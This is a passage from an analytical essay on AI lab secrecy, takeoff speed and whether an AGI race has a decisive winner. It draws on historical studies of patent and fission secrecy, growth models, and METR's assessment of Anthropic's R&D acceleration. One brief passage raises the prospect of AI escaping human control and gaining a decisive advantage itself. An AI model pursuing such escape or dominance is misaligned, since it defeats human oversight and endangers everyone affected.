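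The result is very sensitive to the rival's speed. If the rival keeps a speed of 0.85, because it makes most of its own discoveries, learns from other labs or steals what it needs, the gain never exceeds about five days and disappears after one year. The peak gain is proportional to the square of the initial difference in speed, because a smaller difference means that the leader pulls away more slowly and for less time. Cutting the difference to one sixth, from 0.3 to 0.05, cuts the peak gain to one thirty-sixth. A lab therefore can't tell whether secrecy would gain it months or days unless it knows how much its rivals depend on its publications.

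The leader may not realize, even afterwards, that it stayed secret for too long. In the first version of the model, each extra month of secrecy between the third and sixth years makes the leader worse off, but it is still further ahead than if it had never closed. A manager looking at the overall lead would conclude that the policy was working. The gains are also easier to see than the losses, because the manager can see a rival fall behind but can't see the corrections that outsiders would have sent.

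Secrecy helps less in very short contests than the table suggests. The model assumes that the rival slows down on the day the leader stops publishing, but the rival still has a stock of published work to absorb. Suppose this stock keeps the rival at full speed for six months, while secrecy slows the leader from the first day. The leader then makes up the lost ground only about nine months after it stops publishing, so a lab that stops half a year before AGI only slows itself down. Under these assumptions, secrecy helps the leader in contests lasting roughly one to five years.

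The model leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that research may speed up as AI takes it over, which would make calendar years a poor unit. But it is useful for knowing what to look for in the historical evidence: how quickly the drawbacks of secrecy appear, whether they keep growing, and how much a rival loses when it is cut off.

### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) comes closest to measuring the delay. From July 1940, the US patent office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret. It issued more than 11,000 such orders during the war, on about one application in 25, in areas such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors could not appeal and eventually risked two years in prison for disclosing anything. The office lifted nearly all the orders at once on November 30, 1945.

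The study is possible because secrecy ended on a single date, so an invention filed in 1940 typically stayed secret for years and one filed in 1945 for a few months at most. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, which would have biased a direct comparison of secret and public patents. Gross therefore compared secret patents with public ones of the same year and technical class, and measured how the difference changed between the start and the end of the war. As a check, he did the same for inventions that officials had evaluated and decided not to restrict.

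For firms without wartime research contracts, long secrecy reduced later work. Secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940, after adjusting for general differences between years. Inventions that officials evaluated but left public showed no such difference. The loss appeared among patents filed three to four years after the original and then faded, so Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

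This is decent evidence for the first premise. If outsiders' improvements mostly arrive after three years, a two-year contest will end before their absence hurts the lab. However, patents listed their citations only from 1947, so the data contain little information about the first couple of years after a 1940 filing. The delay was also observed in an economy where inventors built physical devices and waited years for a patent. An AI researcher can read a paper on the day it appears and may test the method that week. The delay in AI is probably much shorter, which weakens the premise, but these patents can't be used to estimate by how much.

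Gross also found that firms that received many secrecy orders in a field tended to stop patenting there. His estimates imply that, relative to their behaviour before the war, a firm with all its wartime applications in a field under secrecy was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none, and about 25 points less likely in 1956–60. Small firms without a government customer accounted for most of this effect. They may have invented less, or they may have kept inventing but stopped filing patents. In either case, the damage lasted until at least 1960, 15 years after the orders ended, but did not grow.

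Secrecy did some harm immediately. Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime chemical patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference. An AI lab largely avoids this harm because it can sell access to a model without explaining how the model was trained.

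The orders also kept the inventions secret from the public, as the government wanted. Before 1945, words that had first appeared in the titles of secret patents spread no faster through books and other patents than comparable new words did. In 1945, use of the words from secret patents jumped. Word counts cannot show, however, what foreign agents learned.

Gross detected no loss of follow-on invention among firms with wartime research contracts, which could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers and other approved people. These firms differed from the rest in other ways, including having a guaranteed customer, but the result at least suggests that limited sharing can preserve some of the benefit of openness. Gross leaves open what would have happened if the secrecy orders had lasted longer. Longer secrecy did more harm in total, but that would be true even if the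 harm were the same every year, so his results don't show that each year was worse than the one before.

### The break in international science after 1914

Losing access to other people's research seems to hurt much sooner. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied what happened when the First World War split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days after publication to reach Harvard's library before the war, and around 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists began a boycott of their German and Austrian colleagues that formally ended only in 1926.

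The share of scientists' citations that went to recent work from the other side fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from their own country. Citations of the other side's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of their former colleagues' recent work rather than refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism.

To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared fields that had depended on the other camp's best work with fields that had not. The enemy camp, mainly Germany, had accounted for 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research, but only 6% of American biologists'. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if they had fared like the biologists. For Italian physicists, who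 had depended on foreign work more than almost anyone, the implied loss was 55% compared with a field that relied only on leading research from home. The most productive scientists lost the most. The general disruption of war doesn't seem to explain the pattern, which holds when Iaria and colleagues exclude chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, or adjust for each country's war deaths.

The fall came within a few years of 1914, and the scientists who had relied on enemy research had not recovered by 1930. The loss therefore looks more like the constant cost in the model than the growing one.

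The implications for an AI lab depend on who else stops publishing. If it alone stops, it can still read everyone else's papers. It gives up the improvements outsiders would have made to its methods, but such improvements took years to arrive in Gross's data. Its rivals lose access to leading work, a loss that hurt quickly after 1914. This is close to the best case for closure. A loss of a third would put the rival at 0.67 of full speed, close to the model's 0.6, although papers are a crude measure of progress and few AI developers depend on a single competitor as heavily as American biochemists depended on Germany.

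Aschenbrenner, however, wanted all the leading American labs to lock down. If they do, each lab immediately stops learning from the others, a loss that his 10% slowdown doesn't include. Staff who move between companies carry some ideas with them, but strict security would try to stop that leak too.

Neither study tests Kantrowitz's main claim. Counts of papers and patents don't show whether a secret project chose a design because it worked or because a director had already promised it. The harm from choosing designs for the second reason could grow every year without appearing in either data set, or it could be small.

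### Fission research from 1939 to the Cold War

Advocates of closure most readily cite the fission physicists as a precedent, because they kept their results secret late in a contest and won it. In March 1939 Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, confirmed that splitting uranium released about two neutrons for each one absorbed, which meant that a chain reaction, and so a bomb, might be possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France had the same result. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the finding secret, while Fermi thought they should publish, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history.

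Szilard's group asked for a voluntary ban on publication, and leading American and British physicists agreed. The official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that Joliot-Curie refused, apparently because one American letter had gone to a journal before everyone had joined. Physicists went on publishing freely for about another year, and self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year after the first attempt, according to Spencer Weart's history in Physics Today, *Scientists with a secret*. The system was working by the time Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California discovered plutonium in December 1940. The group sent its findings to a journal, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, as Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*.

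Closing the field took more than a year, even though the leading researchers knew each other and many feared the same enemy. A single refusal stopped the first attempt. AI labs have more employees and more competitors, so if they planned to close in the final year, they could easily spend most of it getting everyone to agree.

The strongest evidence that short secrecy can work comes from the autumn of 1940, when Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be usable in a reactor. Szilard begged him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually gave in. Situational Awareness retells the story from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and describes what happened in Germany. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. He had no published American figure to check against, and the German project turned to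 heavy water, which Situational Awareness calls a wrong path that "ultimately doomed" the project.

That verdict is stronger than the story supports, since a project that had chosen graphite could still have failed for lack of money, materials or time. But the mechanism is plausible, and the model above omits it. Withholding one number made a difference within months because the rival was about to make a choice that depended on it. Secrecy can bring such a sudden advantage even in a short contest, but nobody can plan for it. Szilard could not have known that Bothe would get his measurement wrong.

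A leading lab that stops sharing its research can make the same kind of error as Bothe, who needed an outsider's result to correct his own. Whether the lab recovers depends on how many independent groups inside it repeat each other's work, and strict compartmentalization discourages this duplication.

Stopping publication can itself reveal secret work. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American scientists had stopped appearing in international journals, and inferred that the United States had started a secret programme. A lab that published steadily and then stopped as it neared AGI would send a similar signal.

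Secrecy worked much less well against the Soviet Union than against Germany. According to *Secrecy versus Openness*, J. Robert Oppenheimer introduced the first formal secrecy rules at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in November 1943 and promised to make them as light as he could. Classification kept growing across the whole project, which had thousands of participants, but it still failed to prevent espionage, according to *Restricted Data*, World History Encyclopedia's review of Alex Wellerstein's history. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Both countries faced the same American secrecy, but in the model's terms, Germany resembled the rival at 0.6 and the Soviet Union resembled the rival at 0.85 or faster.

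The secrecy rules also outlasted the wartime emergency. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists wrote a manuscript soon after the war on the futility of scientific secrecy, which became a test of what they were allowed to publish. In 1946 Congress created a broad category of "restricted data" for atomic information. Some of the harm appeared only later. Needless secrecy about radioactive fallout in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to destroy the Atomic Energy Commission's public credibility, according to *Security Classification of Information*. By 1989 Teller, who had sided with Szilard half a century earlier, was proposing a limit on how long the government could keep information secret, according to OSTI's *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*. This fits Kantrowitz's view that the harm from secrecy builds up slowly, though the clearest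 harm here was a loss of public trust rather than of technical ability.

If he was right about the decay, it starts when a lab closes, not when AGI is near. By December 2026, nearly four years had passed since OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, and anyone who joined in that time had never worked there when it was more open. The gain from secrecy also depends heavily on when the contest ends. Aschenbrenner called for a lockdown in 2024 and expected AGI around 2027, and the gain in the first version of the model happens to peak at three years. If the contest instead runs until 2030, the same lockdown gains nothing.

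## How takeoff speed changes what a lead is worth

The second premise of the case for closure is that little time remains before AGI. Aschenbrenner supported it with a date, but the pace of research just before AGI also matters. If AI speeds up AI research, a rival who is a few months behind can lack advances that would previously have taken years, so a leak would give away much more.

### Months of lead and months of progress

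A six-month lead, roughly the gap between the best open and closed models, represents more progress when research is faster. Suppose the leader's research doubles in speed, and the rival's does the same when it reaches the same capability six months later. The gap grows from six months of progress at the ordinary pace to twelve. If research speeds up tenfold, the gap grows to sixty months, although the rival is still only six months behind on the calendar. A rival without enough chips to speed up would fall further behind on the calendar too. At its old pace, it would need five years to repeat what the leader did in six months.

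A rival that steals the leader's model weights catches up at once, however large the lead, while one that steals its methods must still train a model. If that training takes three months and the leader is progressing at ten times the ordinary pace, the leader will have made another 30 months' worth of ordinary progress by the time the rival's model is ready. In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued for guarding methods first, because any weights stolen then would soon be out of date, but protecting weights becomes more urgent in a fast takeoff.

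A lab that is six months ahead can pause for at most six months, however fast research moves. It could achieve a great deal in that time if AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else, but no more than it could today if the safety work depends on slow experiments or on people reaching agreement.

### When software progress feeds on itself

Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, but better AI can do more of the research. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines which effect would be stronger if AI did all the work of improving AI software and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

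Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do, and let *R* be the amount of research effort. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then

growth rate = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.4, each doubling of *A* slows progress by about 24% if research effort stays the same.

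Once AI does all the research, effort no longer stays the same. Doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* grows in proportion to *A* and the formula becomes

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took four months.

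| λ | β | *r* | Change in time per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −13% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | none | 40 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +7% | 56 months |

*r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.04, *r* would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take only about 1.4% less time than the last.

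The size of the initial jump matters too. Take the last row of the table, where *r* is below 1, and suppose automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight. Progress immediately becomes about 2.5 times as fast (10^0.4). It then slows, but doesn't return to its original pace until software has improved ten-thousandfold. Learning that *r* was 0.8 should therefore not reassure a rival much. A recent speed-up at a lab also doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because the lab may just be partway through the jump.

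Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, based on how much past research effort improved algorithms. But human researchers did that work with a growing supply of chips, so the conclusion may not hold for AI researchers with a fixed supply.

### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

The formula above counts only labour as research effort, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, often by training models. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other, as in economists' standard Cobb-Douglas model. If a shortage of chips keeps the number of experiments fixed, research effort grows only with the square root of *A*, so a λ of 0.6 has the effect of a λ of 0.3. With a β of 0.4, each doubling then takes 7% longer than the one before, whereas without the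 shortage it would take 13% less time.

Eth and Davidson accept that expensive experiments are a bottleneck but think labs may find ways around it. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so labs might be able to run more and more of them on the same chips. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the loop accelerates again if each doubling of software lets the lab run at least 26% more experiments. That seems achievable for small experiments, but it is harder for ideas that prove useful only in the largest models, because a test at that scale uses much of a lab's computing power however efficient the software is.

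A stricter assumption is that labour and chips work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers sit idle while they wait for computing time. Kwa, a METR researcher, examined a similar question about coding and the rest of a researcher's job after Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, research output in a Cobb-Douglas model would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Under fixed proportions, researchers who used their time well would never have more than doubled their code, because writing more would have left too little time for the rest of their work. The eightfold rise is therefore some evidence against fixed proportions, unless much of the extra code was of little use. Kwa's colleagues disagree with parts of his argument, and the argument does not settle how well labour can replace chips.

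Training time also limits takeoff speed. Many software improvements do little for a lab until it trains a new model from scratch, which takes months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added this delay to their forecasting model and found that very fast takeoffs became less likely (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The delay affects how often a lab can produce a new model more than how much each model improves on the last, because a single training run can include many improvements.

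### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the actual pace comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

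METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

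When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is consistent with this. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. METR also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most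 important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Benchmarks are also becoming a poor measure of this. Models now score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, and METR was unsure how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier work. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the public models' research abilities were improving but getting harder to measure.

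Outsiders cannot check the central judgement because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." They included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future models. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Publishing the evidence might therefore not settle the question, but it would let outsiders debate it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

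Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. In a public report in August, Anthropic described a speedup from AI that was significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, though it thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already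 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Kannegieter had asked labs to publish any secret evidence that AGI was near. Anthropic instead let METR, an outside organization, see the evidence and publish a verdict. This is much better than saying nothing, and it probably gave competitors little they could copy. But everyone else still has to judge the second premise by METR's reputation.

### From a doubled pace to a forecast

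Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress implies a much larger gain in the researchers' own work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress, they would need to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because some of the speedup may have other causes.

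Cotra then assumes the same Cobb-Douglas relation between labour and experiments, which implies that researchers with no extra computing power must work four to nine times as fast to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more effort. She estimates that researchers would need to work very roughly ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models. If the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

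The tenfold figure depends heavily on its starting point. If overall progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, as in METR's analysis of all developers, the same steps give a gain of about threefold before the adjustment for harder ideas. A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with what METR found about autonomy. For a researcher to work ten times as fast, no more than a tenth of the original work, which includes meetings, reading and deciding what to try next, can still proceed at human speed. AI would have to be transforming nearly all of that work without yet making major contributions alone.

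Self-reported speedups from AI don't give much independent support. In an experiment by METR (2026), experienced programmers in early 2025 took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. In a later round, the original participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, though neither result ruled out no effect. These later figures may greatly understate the speedup, because people who expected AI to help most were less willing to risk having to work without it. But METR also found that developers' own estimates of their speedup could be quite unreliable. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold speedup of their labour very unlikely, though it says such a speedup would radically shorten timelines.

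In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to revise their forecasts. They work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*. From METR's doubling and its 80% share, they estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

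All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep a team of the world's best humans without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached the 2027 date in several ways.

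| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speedup from each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Use their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

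The dates agree fairly well, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and several start from METR's estimate. Using METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 and keeping the 80% share would cut the speedup due to AI from 1.7 to about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. It would not justify nearly as large a revision.

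Forecasters should change their forecasts when strong evidence arrives, but a lab would be unwise to base an irreversible policy on a forecast that can change as much and as quickly as this one did. In August, Lifland and colleagues published individual forecasts for an automated coder, an easier milestone than a superhuman researcher. Lifland's median was January 2030, so his view has moved by at least two years in three months. The group released the update quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and could not say with confidence why its earlier model had failed.

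### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer contest. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices. Hospitals and other users for whom mistakes are dangerous have good reason to adopt AI slowly too. On this view, the owner of a better model would still need years of work to make use of its advantage.

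Sales have grown faster than this comparison would suggest. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Part of the increase in the growth rate comes from Anthropic, which was growing much faster than OpenAI and made up more of the total each year. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption, since a company can buy access to a model long before it reorganises its work around one.

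AI research poses a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A frontier lab can use a new model the day it finishes training, with no outside customer to persuade and usually no regulator to satisfy. Its employees already work on computers and know the technology well. The obstacles that slow AI in a hospital hardly apply, so software could improve quickly inside a few labs while the rest of the economy changes slowly. The doubled pace that METR estimated is compatible with both. Slow adoption would matter again when a lab tried to turn better software into wealth or power.

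### What each speed implies for openness

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the whole process, there is no short final stretch in which to close off research. A six-month lead stays worth about six months, rivals have years to catch up, and improvements from outsiders arrive in time to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining AI to a few trusted developers because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They prefer to build many defences that don't depend on controlling who has the technology.

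The case for secrecy is stronger at double pace, but further secrecy may achieve little. In the earlier example, a lab stops publishing while its rival still has six months of published work to absorb. At the ordinary pace, with AGI a year away, secrecy cuts the lab's progress over that year to 85% of what it would have been and the rival's to 80%. The lab gains only 5% of a year's progress on its rival, or about 18 days. If both work twice as fast and the rival uses up the published work in three months, the rival's progress falls to 70% while the lab's stays at 85%. The lab then gains 15% of a year's progress at the doubled pace, or almost two months, which equals nearly four months of ordinary progress. But the leading labs stopped publishing most of their main methods years ago, so they have already had much of whatever benefit secrecy can bring.

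If AI progress becomes ten times faster, a publication delay that once seemed moderate can amount to near-total secrecy. When a lab publishes its methods a year late, outsiders see work that is out of date by ten years of ordinary progress. They could still learn from it, but they would have little chance of improving what the lab was using. A rival six months behind would learn nothing new from it at either pace. A six-month delay would therefore protect the lab equally well against that rival, though rivals further behind would learn more than they would under a year's delay.

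Disclosure also has to become more frequent as AI progress speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a safety report published every six months would cover as much progress as now takes five years. Governments might not learn that a lab had automated its research until several stronger models had followed.

Fast progress also leaves less time to protect the lead. Aschenbrenner thought securing weights against a determined state would take years of preparation. Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman researcher in 2027, and they think China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. They don't think any company is on track to make such a system safe, so they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

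## Whether the race has a single decisive winner

A lab or country can be years ahead in research without having won the race. The third premise of the case for closure is that whoever leads at the end gains a lasting advantage over everyone else. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because it believed the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

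Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Arguments that AI will have a decisive winner often conflate the claims that somebody will reach AGI first, that the leader will be far ahead when superintelligence arrives, and that the leader can keep its rivals from catching up later. The first could be true even if the runner-up followed within weeks, and the second is more likely in a fast takeoff. Neither amounts to a decisive advantage unless the third is also true.

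The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the economies of industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Britain was first and stayed far ahead for decades. But it couldn't stop the United States and Germany from industrialising, and by 1900 both were making more steel than Britain.

### From better models to lasting power

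According to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless the winner has a "theory of victory" that connects better AI to an outcome it wants. In the theory of victory behind the third premise, the leader's AI speeds up its research, and the leader turns the results into military and cyber power, which it uses to stop rivals from catching up.

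Faster research needs chips, electricity and time for training runs, but it can happen entirely inside a lab's data centres. A lab can gain cyber power almost as easily. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the makers of Firefox, with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker with such a model could have exploited similar bugs in other software before anyone fixed them. That advantage shrinks as defenders fix bugs, so the attacker has to use it quickly.

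Other kinds of military power take longer to build. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead would let projects associated with the Communist Party dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replied that someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, make the drones and train the units that use them. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never says which capability China would lead in, by how much, or whether the lead would outlast the next model release.

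Dominating a nuclear power is harder still, because the leader would have to overcome that country's nuclear deterrent. Bostrom mentioned robots that track submarines as one way AI might weaken nuclear deterrence. Those robots would have to work against nearly every submarine at once, and the leader would have to trust them without a realistic test.

Stopping rivals from catching up depends mostly on political will. A government could tighten export controls, sabotage data centres or threaten war, and it would have to keep this up for as long as the rival kept trying. The rival might also act first. Bauschard cites FP Analytics, which warned in 2025 that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

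In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) reports an argument by Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, that self-improving AI makes denial unnecessary. A country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more, but Brose argues that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because the leader's better AI keeps improving faster. Even if he is right, the leader may not gain lasting control. A rival that is always six months behind still gets every capability six months later, including defences against attacks it was once vulnerable to. Brose's argument therefore depends on the leader gaining something within those six months that the rival cannot survive or undo. If progress eventually levels off, the rival catches up anyway.

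Bauschard also points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet treats it as a tool the state controls when he discusses China. A country that builds the strongest AI but can't control it has no decisive advantage, although the AI itself might have one.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed recent case for a large American lead. Anthropic expects that by 2028 there will be transformative AI, which changes the economy and the balance of power as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In one scenario, the United States stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese labs' access to American chips in foreign data centres and prevents them from distilling American models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models are only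 a few months behind, and China gains ground by putting them to use faster.

The lead in the first scenario comes mainly from chips, which Anthropic expects to lead to better algorithms too. Anthropic cites a forecast that China's Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

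An elevenfold advantage in chips would matter a great deal even if both countries knew the same methods. If better methods bring a threefold gain each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, having 11 times the chips is equivalent to a lead of about two years in methods. If both countries' stocks of chips also triple every year, it is equivalent to about one year. By this rough calculation, chips alone would provide the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for. Secret methods could add to that lead, but the paper's three main recommendations, which are to enforce chip controls, stop distillation and export American AI, do not include publishing less research.

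Anthropic's paper is also much more cautious about victory than the third premise requires. Anthropic avoids calling the competition a race because that suggests "there is a finish line". It thinks model quality matters most but lists three other fronts: adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability. A country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by using them better. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, similarly count at least five races between the United States and China. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its figures, but on this point its paper supports closure less than one might expect.

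### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, if its economy outgrew all the others. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so if two of them grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought's essay considers what happens if AI and robots do all the work. Output can then buy more workers, who produce more output, and a larger economy may grow at a faster rate than a smaller one. In the essay's simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which gives

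*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The table applies this to two economies that begin with 60% and 40% of world output. The formula makes the larger economy infinite at a finite date, which is impossible, so the table shows how far along they are towards that date.

| Time elapsed | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
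|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader has to start with more than half of world output, or the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks that a gain like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution could raise that share to about 70%, and that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt the leader, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a fast-growing economy could recover quickly.

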